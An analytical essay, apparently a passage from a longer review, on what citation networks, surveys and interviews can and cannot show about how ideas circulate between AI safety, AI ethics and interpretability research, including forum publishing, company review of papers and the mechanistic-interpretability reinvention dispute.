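Researchers can estimate how many published papers they have missed by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one list has 400 papers, another has 300, and 200 are on both. The first list contains two-thirds of the papers on the second, so it probably contains about two-thirds of the field, which would then have about 600 papers. The two lists together have 500, so about 100 are missing from both. The estimate is too low if the lists favour the same well-known papers, as lists of AI safety research probably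 do. The method also can't count documents that never become public, such as internal company memos, because they can't appear on either list.

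## Does a citation show who learned from whom?

Even a complete citation database holds only the references that authors chose to list. Researchers who use those references to trace learning assume that authors list the works they learned from and leave out the rest. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) argue that citation analysis depends on this assumption but often leaves it unstated. They say that knowledge flows when an author takes an insight, such as a method or a finding, from a publication and uses it in new work. The assumption fails when authors cite works they learned little from or omit works they learned a lot from, and they often do both.

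### Credit or persuasion?

The sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists give their results away by publishing them and get recognition in return, so they have a duty to name the people whose work they used. On this view, training and peer review enforce the duty. Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, a review of the competing theories, explains that this became known as the normative theory of citing. If this theory is right, a citation to an ethics paper in a safety paper is good evidence that the safety researcher learned something from it.

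The rival account is that authors cite to win arguments. Nigel Gilbert wrote in 1977 that they pick papers their readers already respect, and Bruno Latour added that some references may be irrelevant to the claim and included "just for display". On this view, a citation shows whom the readers respect, and the author may have learned nothing from the cited work.

Researchers can also have both motives for a single citation. When Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers about 900 of their references, they gave more than one motive for about 70% of them, and persuasion was the most common. But the respondents probably took "persuasiveness" to mean building a case, and people can build a case from work they learned a great deal from.

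The strongest version of the persuasion account, that authors cite mainly to drop famous names, has done badly in tests. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield reasoned that authors with short reference lists would keep the references that mattered most to them. In all four fields they studied, shorter lists had a smaller share of authoritative works. Name-dropping is therefore unlikely to be the main motive, but this doesn't show that authors learned from the references they kept.

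### Citations without influence

In 2018, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 people who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. The main question was how much each reference had influenced the research choices in the paper. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022) reports answers from 9,380 people about 17,154 references in 15 fields. Excluding self-citations, 54% of references had at most a minor influence, such as an added sentence in the discussion. Only 17.6% had shaped a core part of the paper or motivated the whole project.

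The 54% would include references that taught the author something without changing the project, because these count as minor. The sample also overrepresented obscure papers compared with ordinary reference lists, because the team drew equal numbers of cited papers from every level of the citation ranking. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6.2% for a paper with one citation to 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Only 15% of the people contacted finished the survey, and computer science was not among the 15 fields.

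The rise in influence with citation counts suggests that authors don't cite famous papers mostly for show. It also means that a network understates the influence of a field's best-known papers if it counts every citation equally.

Some authors may not have read what they cite. A 1975 textbook on sociobiology got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Robert Broadus found 148 later papers that cited both works, and 23% of them repeated the mistake. Their authors probably copied the reference, though some may also have read the article.

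### Can a program tell why authors cite?

Surveys are slow, so many researchers classify citations by reading the text around them. Their results depend heavily on the categories they use and the papers they choose. In 1975 one team sorted 706 references in 30 physics articles and judged 41% of them perfunctory and 14% negative. Another team, with its own categories and 43 physics articles, got 20% and 5%. Bornmann and Leibel report that Donner and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the citations in the Web of Science only give background.

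Language models make it possible to classify far more citations. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tested open, general-purpose models on the task, whereas earlier work had mostly used models trained on scientific text. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a language model labelled each citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. It was given the citing paper's title, the section heading and the sentences around the citation. Its agreement with the majority of three human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model was given no information about the cited paper, so it couldn't check whether the citing paper described it correctly.

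Even a perfect classifier could identify only how an author presents a reference. An author may mention in passing the paper that inspired the project, or spend a paragraph on a competing method found when the work was nearly finished. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that people who judge from the text can overestimate how many citations are merely rhetorical, because authors don't always make clear what influenced them. A contrasting citation can also reflect a strong influence, as when a safety researcher starts a project because an ethics paper seemed wrong.

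### Influence without a citation

Two biologists, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, looked for influences that authors had not cited. In a study published in 1986, they read 15 randomly chosen papers on the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew, and listed the earlier work that had visibly influenced each one. Citing all of this work would have taken at least 719 references. The papers had 216, or 30%. The best paper covered 64% of its influences, and at least one had no references.

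The sample is tiny, and the result depends on what two readers counted as an influence. Nicolaisen reports that the pair later called 30% typical of botany, zoology, psychology and other fields they knew, but they were judging from experience. On the other hand, they could count only influences visible in the text, so the 719 would not include a remark over lunch that changed an experiment.

Some influences go uncited because everyone knows them. Researchers who train a neural network rarely cite the papers that introduced backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each of the network's weights should change. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and it can make citation trends misleading. If safety teams adopted an auditing method from AI ethics, they might cite its inventors for a few years and then stop, so that citations fell even though every team was using the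 method.

Other ideas spread through talks, posts and conversations. Authors surveyed by Teplitskiy and colleagues were more likely to have discovered highly cited papers than lightly cited ones through colleagues and presentations. These discoveries left a trace because the authors then cited the papers. If a colleague explains an idea well enough, the listener may use it without looking up the source. An alignment researcher who redesigns an experiment after reading a forum comment may thank the commenter in the acknowledgements, which a citation network doesn't include. Even a formal reference to a forum post may be missing from the database.

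### AI's citations to other fields, 1950 to 2022

Two older studies used citations to argue that AI research had turned away from other disciplines. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft's academic database to trace AI's references from 1950 onwards. Early AI papers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones referred most strongly to mathematics and computer science. Frank and colleagues also found that AI researchers relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science, and that the social and behavioural sciences were not keeping up with the volume of AI research. But those sciences may have fallen behind without losing interest in AI. If the number of AI papers triples and sociologists cite as many of them as before, the share they cite falls to a third of what it was.

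*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) studied about 77,000 language processing papers containing 3.1 million citations. The share of citations that went to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. The share that went to other language processing papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. These trends overlap because most language processing papers probably count as computer science.

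The study also measured the diversity of citations with an index,

diversity = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of citations that goes to each field. An even split between two fields gives 0.5, and an 80/20 split gives 0.32. In their abstract, Wahle and colleagues report a fall from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Their detailed results give 0.31 as the end point for citations that language processing papers receive. For the citations those papers make, which are the better evidence of what researchers read, the reported fall is smaller, at 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. Over the same period, the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

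### Correcting for size and growth

Researchers in a growing field will cite the field's own work more even if their habits don't change, because there is more of it to cite. Suppose a young field has 1,000 papers and its neighbours have 4,000. Its researchers are four times as likely to cite a given paper from their own field as a given paper from outside it. Half of their citations then go outside the field (4,000 out of 4 × 1,000 + 4,000). Later the field has 4,000 papers and its neighbours have 8,000. With the same habits, only a third of the citations go outside (8,000 out of 4 × 4,000 + 8,000).

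To separate habits from size, a researcher can calculate the preference directly:

preference = (own-field citations / own-field papers) ÷ (outside citations / outside papers)

| | Early | Later, same habits | Later, more inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the field | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Papers outside it | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of citations going outside | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Preference for own field | 4 | 4 | 8 |

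The outside share falls in both later cases, but the field has become more inward-looking only in the last column.

The same arithmetic applies to language processing. The share of the field's citations that went to its own papers doubled from 20% to 40% between 2000 and 2020, which raised the ratio of inside to outside citations from 0.25 to 0.67. Growth alone would explain this if the number of language processing papers had grown 2.7 times as much as the number outside the field, for example if the first had grown eightfold and the second threefold. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that the field's growth may have driven some of the trends. They didn't adjust for the general rise in publications, though they doubted that doing so would change their conclusions. They also note that the field's self-citation didn't reach the average for all 23 fields until 2022.

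They did use another baseline, the average share of citations that all fields give to a discipline, which they subtracted from the share that language processing gives it. Language processing gives computer science 73.9 percentage points more than average, linguistics 6.3 points more and psychology 5.0 points less. This corrects for some disciplines attracting more citations from all fields, but not for the growth of language processing itself.

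The preference formula also has a weakness, which is that its result depends on which outside papers are counted. Few alignment researchers would cite a paper on crop diseases, so including all of science would make almost any field look extremely inward. Authors also tend to cite recent work, so a fast-growing field can look more inward because more of its papers are recent. It would be better to count only papers from the last few years in fields that researchers could plausibly cite.

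### A citation network and a survey side by side

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) combined citations with a survey to test the common complaint that interpretability research has little effect on how people build models. They defined interpretability broadly, to include analyses of how models behave.

To build their citation network, Mosbach and colleagues started with every paper published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language processing conferences. They added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They took the original papers' subfields from conference records and used a classifier to label the rest. The classifier's overall score was modest (an F1 of 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but it correctly identified whether a paper was about interpretability 78% of the time in one test and 88%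 in another.

More than half of the citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but interpretability didn't stand out, because other subfields also received many outside citations. Interpretability papers had the second-highest median betweenness centrality, behind papers on large language models. But a high score may partly reflect a paper's number of links, as it may for brokers in co-authorship networks.

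Researchers mostly cited influential interpretability papers as background, but cited other influential papers mostly for their methods. The study also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar's software rated as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of these proposed new methods, so interpretability work evidently had some practical use. Because the study chose papers already rated as highly influenced, this figure doesn't show how common such use was.

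Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, the software rated 22 as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper and 28 as highly influenced by none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably didn't drive the field's most influential work. The 28 papers support that conclusion, but 22 out of 50 is a substantial minority. The ratings also miss any influence that a paper doesn't cite.

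The survey covered some of the influence that citations miss. It had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that 61%, 60% said interpretability research had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Such a change may affect every later project without leading to a citation in any of them. Most respondents thought that progress in the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but still possible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

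Among respondents, 72% said interpretability was "very important" for work on bias, while 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models. This broadly matches the citations, in which bias and reasoning were common themes among the papers interpretability had influenced, and model architecture was less common.

The agreement between the survey and the citation network is encouraging, but both could be wrong in the same direction. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks as well as public mailing lists, and people who value interpretability may have been more likely to answer. PhD students made up 41% of respondents. The citation network left out machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS. It also left out blogs and the Alignment Forum, where researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch often at odds with language processing, publish much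 of their work. Some survey respondents said such posts had influenced them, and the network could not include that influence.

### Do the errors cancel out?

Defenders of citation analysis generally accept that individual reference lists are unreliable. Henry Small argued in 1987 that the question is whether references indicate influence in the aggregate. Anton Nederhof and Anthony van Raan similarly argued that valid patterns would emerge from a large enough sample even if authors cited mostly at random.

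This works for what Bornmann and Leibel call noise, the random scatter in authors' decisions about what to cite, but not for bias, which pushes many authors the same way. Suppose that ethics papers cite safety papers 1,000 times and safety papers cite ethics papers 200 times. If 46% of citations in each direction reflect more than a minor influence, that leaves 460 and 92, and the ratio is still five to one. But if safety authors cite ethics papers mainly because reviewers expect a sentence about social harms, the share in that direction might be only 20%. That leaves 460 and 40, a ratio of 11.5 to one. Collecting ten times as many papers would still give the wrong ratio of five to one, with a smaller margin of error.

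Large citation flows can therefore support claims about how attention shifts between fields, if the researcher corrects for size and has reason to think that citing habits are similar. Citations are much weaker evidence of how a single idea spread. If each citation has a 54% chance of reflecting little or no influence, a paper with four citations has about a 9% chance (0.54⁴) that all four reflect little or no influence. Finding no citations is even less informative, since the idea may have spread through a talk or become too familiar to cite.

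Young fields have the same problem of small numbers. The forum post that counted safety papers at three large conferences found nine for 2019. If each had 30 references and 5% of those went to AI ethics, there would be about 14 citations to AI ethics that year, and one paper with a long related-work section could double that number. AI safety has also grown very fast since then, so the share of its citations that go to its own papers would probably have risen whatever its researchers thought of AI ethics.

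Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted citations between AI safety and AI ethics. A researcher who did could also survey the citing authors. Each author could rate the influence of two references, as in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, and then name one influence from the other field that their paper doesn't cite. Comparing the answers from safety and ethics authors would show whether one group leaves such influences uncited more often than the other.

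## How does alignment research circulate, according to the people who do it?

Alignment researchers say their work circulates first in conversation, then through shared drafts, forum posts, preprints and social media. Some results later go to a conference, but many never do. Reference lists record little of this, so the evidence must come from interviews, surveys and journalism, which have their own sampling problems.

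### From conversation to forum post

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean chose interviews on the premise that many of the field's ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at companies and shared offices. This was not a finding of the project, but other researchers say similar things.

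In a 2023 post on LessWrong, the AI professor David Krueger listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities tend to give for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They already work with everyone they want to talk to. They don't know how to write machine learning papers. And they are busy with other things, and nobody wants to do it. The list appears in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from late 2025 that is the fullest published collection of testimony on the subject. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of the research the article criticises. The article discloses this.)

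Krueger was summarising what people tend to say, so the list can't show how common each reason is. It also doesn't include the fear that reviewers would reject the work, which people may be less willing to admit.

The first reason makes sense if the audience is small and nearby. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often share offices, friends and sometimes homes with people at AI companies and funders. Speaking about choosing members for a new team, independent researcher Alex Altair told the outlet that everything is easier with someone you already know and can just message. The same presumably applies to asking for comments on an idea.

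Some of these conversations are public. EleutherAI, a research group that works mostly in public, published a series of blog posts on alignment that came largely out of discussions on its chat server, according to *EleutherAI* (2022). It also ran an alignment reading group with a curriculum adapted from a Cambridge course. That was four years ago, when the field was much smaller.

Drafts are harder to trace than posts, and researchers say little about them in interviews. The best evidence is in acknowledgements, such as McLean's, which thank nine people by name and many of the interviewees for comments on early drafts.

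Researchers often post their work next on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, both host quick, detailed discussion that is rare in traditional venues. New members of the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones. A job in alignment isn't enough, though a record of good posts on LessWrong may be. Once admitted, members can post new work without the approval that a conference would require for each paper.

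Two of McLean's interviewees argued that AI safety needs more contact with academia. McLean writes that researchers share a big fraction of their work only on the forums. This saves them the effort of fitting a paper to academic conventions, but the work gets less review and is, on average, of lower quality. McLean gives no figure, but the 2022 collection of alignment writing contained three times as many forum posts as arXiv papers.

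The choice of forum can also limit who reads a result. LessWrong has hosted posts on transhumanism and on how AI systems might bargain with imagined copies of one another. Krueger wrote there that such material leads some established academics to dismiss the people on the site as overconfident amateurs. Those academics may therefore never see sound results posted there.

### Preprints, social media and conferences

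Speed is the reason researchers give most often for skipping or postponing formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might say, "We can't be standing around writing." Adam Gleave, the founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

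Most of this is true of machine learning in general. Researchers throughout the field post preprints, and their reviewers are unpaid and overworked. ICML has condemned reviewers who use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Speed can explain why an alignment result appears first as a preprint, but not fully why it never reaches a conference, since authors can post a preprint and submit the same paper. Krueger's second and third reasons, lack of practice and lack of time, better explain why researchers don't submit the paper.

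Transformer reports a complaint from language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Someone could test this by sampling forum posts that announce a new method and asking specialists to look for earlier versions.

Several readers objected to the article. One replied to Transformer that most scholars in MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, do publish at a main conference. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date because training programmes no longer recruit mainly among effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). Neither gave figures, and anonymous comments deserve little weight. But the claim about MATS is easy to check because the programme's scholars put their names on their papers.

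### What companies let their staff publish

Researchers at AI companies also need permission to publish. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they turned their research into products. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers having room for research with no commercial use but suspects this would be harder now.

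A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named, described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. The former employee said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The review also affected which projects people were willing to start, the former employee said, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company might not release. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

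The evidence for this serious charge is thin. It comes from one or two anonymous former employees, and the article includes no response from OpenAI. Outsiders would probably struggle to get much better evidence, because the people who know most still work there.

If the account is accurate, the projects that nobody starts may matter more than the papers that reviewers block. Suppose a company's researchers have 40 ideas for studies, half of which would produce reassuring results and half worrying ones. The researchers expect trouble and drop ten of the worrying ideas. Reviewers then clear nearly all of the reassuring papers but only five of the ten remaining worrying ones.

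| | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 20 | 20 |
| Studies carried out | 20 | 10 |
| Papers published | 18 | 5 |

Of the 23 published papers, 18 (78%) are reassuring, although only half of the possible results were. Someone who inspected the company's review files would find five blocked papers with worrying results, but 15 worrying results are missing from the public record.

Some groups outside the companies also withhold results. Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, thought that researchers such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, had been too secretive. These researchers feared that their findings would help developers build more capable systems or attract more investment to the AI race. McLean approached several MIRI staff, but none were available for an interview, so the institute's own account is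 missing.

### Who checks the work?

A result that circulates without formal review can still get careful criticism in forum comments or from another team that tries to reproduce it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of such checks in ten alignment papers. Navaie argues that alignment needs stricter standards of evidence than ordinary AI research because alignment researchers try to show that a disaster won't happen, which good average performance can't show.

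| What Navaie looked for | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research.

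The test is too strict to support that conclusion. A paper posted in March can't cite a replication that another team publishes in June. To find out whether other people check alignment results, someone would have to search later papers and the forums for attempts to reproduce each result. Navaie also didn't code any ordinary machine learning papers in the same way, so the figures can't show whether alignment is worse. One person did all the coding. Navaie presents the ten papers as a pilot for a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

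Extra rounds of comments on a draft may also fail to catch errors if the commenters share its author's expectations. Transformer quotes researchers who reviewed claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals of their own. They found that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping and tight-knit set of authors, many of whom were already convinced that very powerful AI is near. The reviewers compared this with research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiasm led scientists to read too much into what the animals did. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

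### One community or several?

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe how AI safety research circulates. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The groups have a common interest in effective altruism, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority).

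The team studied four places where this community forms and spreads its ideas, which a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where its members worked, lists as follows:

- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting, which includes estimates of when AI will reach human level
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

According to Ahmed and colleagues, these activities reinforce one another. Their paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. On this account, a forum post can both report a result and draw in readers who later write posts of their own.

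Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that the team began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund collapsed later that year when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt. The team also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, a career site with roots in effective altruism.

This starting point partly determined the result, as it does when researchers collect papers by following citations. People who received money from the same fund, or found jobs through the same site, are connected by definition. A team that had started with people who publish robustness papers at NeurIPS might have found many who had never heard of the fund or the site. Some of the fund's grantees were barely part of the community. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix on another podcast, *Resisting AI and the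 Consolidation of Power* (2024), that they included computer science professors who used the money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

The part of the claim about shared values is weaker. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, and a second project by the Princeton group examined what alignment researchers do at work. Ahmed told Overthink that most interviewees were earnest, but not all were effective altruists or longtermists. Many seemed to want a place where they could discuss these risks and be taken seriously. Some wore effective altruism merchandise but said they only liked the community. McLean's interviewees all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but McLean found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect.

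The evidence for shared channels is better. Ahmed and Transformer's sources both describe researchers who post unreviewed work on forums and build on one another's posts very quickly. But people can read the same forum, apply to the same funders and still disagree about whether AI is likely to take over. The term "epistemic community" fits a large part of AI safety if it requires only common channels and methods, but a smaller part if it also requires common values. That smaller part is easiest to find at the paper's four sites.

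A later essay, *Contesting AI Safety* in Tech Policy Press, cites the paper when it describes an epistemic culture that drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. Establishing how far that culture drives policy would also require evidence from the officials who make the decisions.

Ahmed told Hendrix about another problem with tracing influence. Ahmed said the team had seen people on the forums suggest that a project should play down its link to effective altruism. There is no figure for how often this happens, but when a project does this, readers can't tell from the published work which community produced it.

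The paper itself took an unusual route to publication. It circulated as a talk and, apparently, as a 2023 preprint with a different title before appearing in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had looked for papers that were struggling to get published. Earlier reviewers had called some of these papers too negative about the computing community or too sweeping. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Critics of AI safety had responded to unsympathetic reviewers much as safety researchers do, by turning to a friendlier venue, though that doesn't make the paper wrong.

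### Do researchers work across disciplines?

Most of the testimony so far comes from AI safety researchers or people who study them. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers across AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They mainly wanted to know why so few researchers in these fields run studies with human participants, but also asked about collaboration.

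They found most of their respondents through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and sorted them by main research area:

| Main area | Survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 32 | 6 |
| Sociotechnical (how AI systems and society affect each other) | 26 | 5 |
| Governance | 25 | 4 |
| Normative (ethics and values) | 10 | 2 |

Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that AI safety is more siloed than AI ethics. But "technical" and "AI safety" are different categories. Someone who writes algorithms to remove bias from hiring software is a technical researcher in AI ethics, and someone who studies treaties on dangerous AI is a governance researcher in AI safety. The finding could mean that technical researchers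 in both fields collaborate less with other disciplines. Comparing technical safety researchers with technical ethics researchers would test this, though with only 32 people, both groups would be small.

The sample could also overstate how much people collaborate. The conference exists to bring the two communities together, so people who avoid the other community are less likely to attend. In the survey, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area.

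The interviews suggest some reasons why work fails to cross between disciplines. One normative researcher said that the methods differ but "the mental structure is the same", and that the hard part was finding the right people. A technical researcher suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against universities because much of the field's good research has come from elsewhere. A governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". Someone from the sociotechnical group thought that its attempts at bridging hadn't quite worked that year.

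Junior researchers depend heavily on their supervisors. One PhD student, whose adviser wanted better benchmark scores, planned to include the social questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. If the student succeeds, a program that classifies the papers by title and abstract may well miss the part the student cares about most. To build a network, the student wrote to strangers and, like two other interviewees, turned to student groups.

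All six authors have done research with human participants, and they conclude that the field undervalues such research. They disclose this background and acknowledge that people who agreed to an interview probably already favoured such work. They also note that company researchers are underrepresented. Of the 17 interviewees, 14 worked or studied at universities and only one worked in industry, so the study adds little about how results get out of companies.

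### The same few witnesses

The sources agree partly because they draw on the same people. Gleave and Krueger both appear in Transformer's article and among McLean's 17 interviewees. Krueger also wrote the 2023 post, and Gleave commented on a draft of McLean's interviews and founded the organisation that published them. Both are well placed to know how the field works, but a reader who found the same complaint in the article, the post and the interviews might mistake two people's views for three independent reports. McLean doesn't name the two interviewees who wanted more contact with academia, so readers can't check whether they are Gleave and Krueger.

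Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called AI safety too insular, but they were answering a question about the community's biggest mistakes, which invites criticism. Only two of the eight were talking mainly about contact with academia. The others meant relations with AI ethics, neglect of other disciplines, or off-putting jargon. Even if McLean had picked the 17 at random, the result would be consistent with anywhere from 26% to 69% of the field holding this view. McLean warns, however, that each count is a minimum, because not every topic came up in every interview.

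People also tend to give flattering reasons for what they do. Saying that the world may have only two years left sounds better than saying that writing papers is tedious. Altair's remark about knowing people isn't especially flattering, which makes it more convincing than most of the talk about speed. Most of the quotations come from founders and professors, who may have forgotten what it is like to have nobody to send a draft to.

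Asking about particular results would reduce both problems. A researcher could pick 50 forum posts at random and ask each author who saw the idea first, who commented on the draft, and whether a preprint or conference paper followed. The researcher could then compare the answers with the public dates of the later versions. Starting from conference papers and working backwards would be easier, but it would leave out every result that appeared only on the forum.

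There is hardly any comparable evidence for AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded the field, and Bo and colleagues mixed it with safety. One of the few first-hand accounts is *Abstracted Away* (2026), by three critical AI researchers who felt alienated in computational research communities. They found one another, then mentors with similar experiences, and then a group of technology scholars around Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of the three hosted a reading group there on a paper about the eugenic roots of modern AI ideologies. The three then discussed why the session had felt so different from their usual surroundings, and that conversation grew into *Abstracted Away*.

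Many alignment researchers could tell a similar story about LessWrong. Three people can't represent a field, but their account is a reason not to assume that AI safety is unusual in relying on trusted circles. No one can say which of the two communities is harder to enter until someone asks ethics researchers the same interview questions.

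## Do the maps and the interviews agree?

The maps and the interviews agree on one main point and rarely contradict each other, mostly because they cover different things. The networks and text comparisons draw on thousands of papers, while the interviews and surveys draw on little more than a hundred people. The interviewers also seldom asked about the links counted in the networks.

| Claim | Networks and text | Interviews, surveys and reporting | Comparison |
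|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart | Yes, but the labelling inflates the 83.1% homophily | Some of McLean's interviewees criticised relations with AI ethics | Agree on direction, but not on any size |
| They share problems | Seven kinds of risk appear in both literatures | 77 of 93 researchers identify with several areas, but they didn't compare problems | Interviews nearly silent |
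| A few people connect the fields | The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of paths, against 53% with shuffled labels | Researchers say personal contacts matter, but don't describe a connecting elite | Neither gives much support |
| Ideas move outside journals | The two main corpora leave out forum posts | Researchers describe conversations, drafts and forums | Networks silent |
| AI safety has little contact with universities | Universities are the most central institutions in a network of 200 well-known papers | Two of McLean's interviewees want more contact with academia | Apparent conflict |

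The agreement between the maps and the interviews on separate collaboration is weaker than it looks. Someone who calls AI safety insular may well be right, but we can't infer from that remark how high homophily would be without the labelling effect.

The conflict over universities may come from two meanings of "contact". The network records the affiliations authors list, while McLean's interviewees were talking about contact with academia as a community.

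### Two groups that study the same models

Interpretability research is a better test because it has a written history as well as citation data and first-hand complaints. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the separate origins of two groups that try to work out what happens inside language models.

The older group came out of language processing. Its members were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, started a workshop called BlackboxNLP in 2018, and had a track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020.

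The newer group began with image models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of blog posts that OpenAI researchers started in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. Language research was then at the edge of machine learning. Saphra had found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any computational linguistics conference. (This is a raw count, so part of the gap may reflect how many papers each conference publishes.)

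In 2021 the mechanistic researchers turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic approach, which had been new in computer vision, directly continued existing work in language processing. For example, language researchers already used probes, which are small programs trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal numbers. By 2019, they had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Mechanistic researchers later adopted probes and faced many of the same criticisms.

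Some of the newer group's work did go further. Language researchers had already described individual attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words. Mechanistic researchers then explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a pattern, such as predicting "B" after "ABABA".

The two groups had few chances to notice each other. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know the mechanistic researchers existed, and the mechanistic researchers may have mistaken the language researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

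Other researchers complained once the newer group began to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas, another researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The publication Transformer was still reporting the same complaint in late 2025.

These complaints are social media posts from one side of the dispute, and the two researchers who wrote *Mechanistic?* have published in the older tradition. But they discussed the paper with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher. Nanda had also conceded at a 2023 panel that the group's new interest in peer-reviewed conferences didn't extend to the specialist language venues. The computational linguistics association's preprint rules, which it has since changed, had also discouraged submissions.

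### What citations would miss

A topic model would probably put much of the two groups' work in the same topics, because their methods are so similar, but a co-authorship network might well separate the groups. The safety and ethics maps seem to show a similar pattern, although safety and ethics researchers differ more in what they study than these two groups do.

Citations could test the complaint about reinvention. If mechanistic papers on probing rarely cited the earlier papers on probing, even after correcting for how much there was to cite, the complaint would be stronger. But most of the newer group's early work would be missing from the database, so the group would seem to appear in 2023, when it had already been active for three years.

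Citations can also be misleading about where a method began. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper published that year about editing facts stored in a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. If newcomers followed the guide and cited the 2022 paper, a citation map would date the method two years too late.

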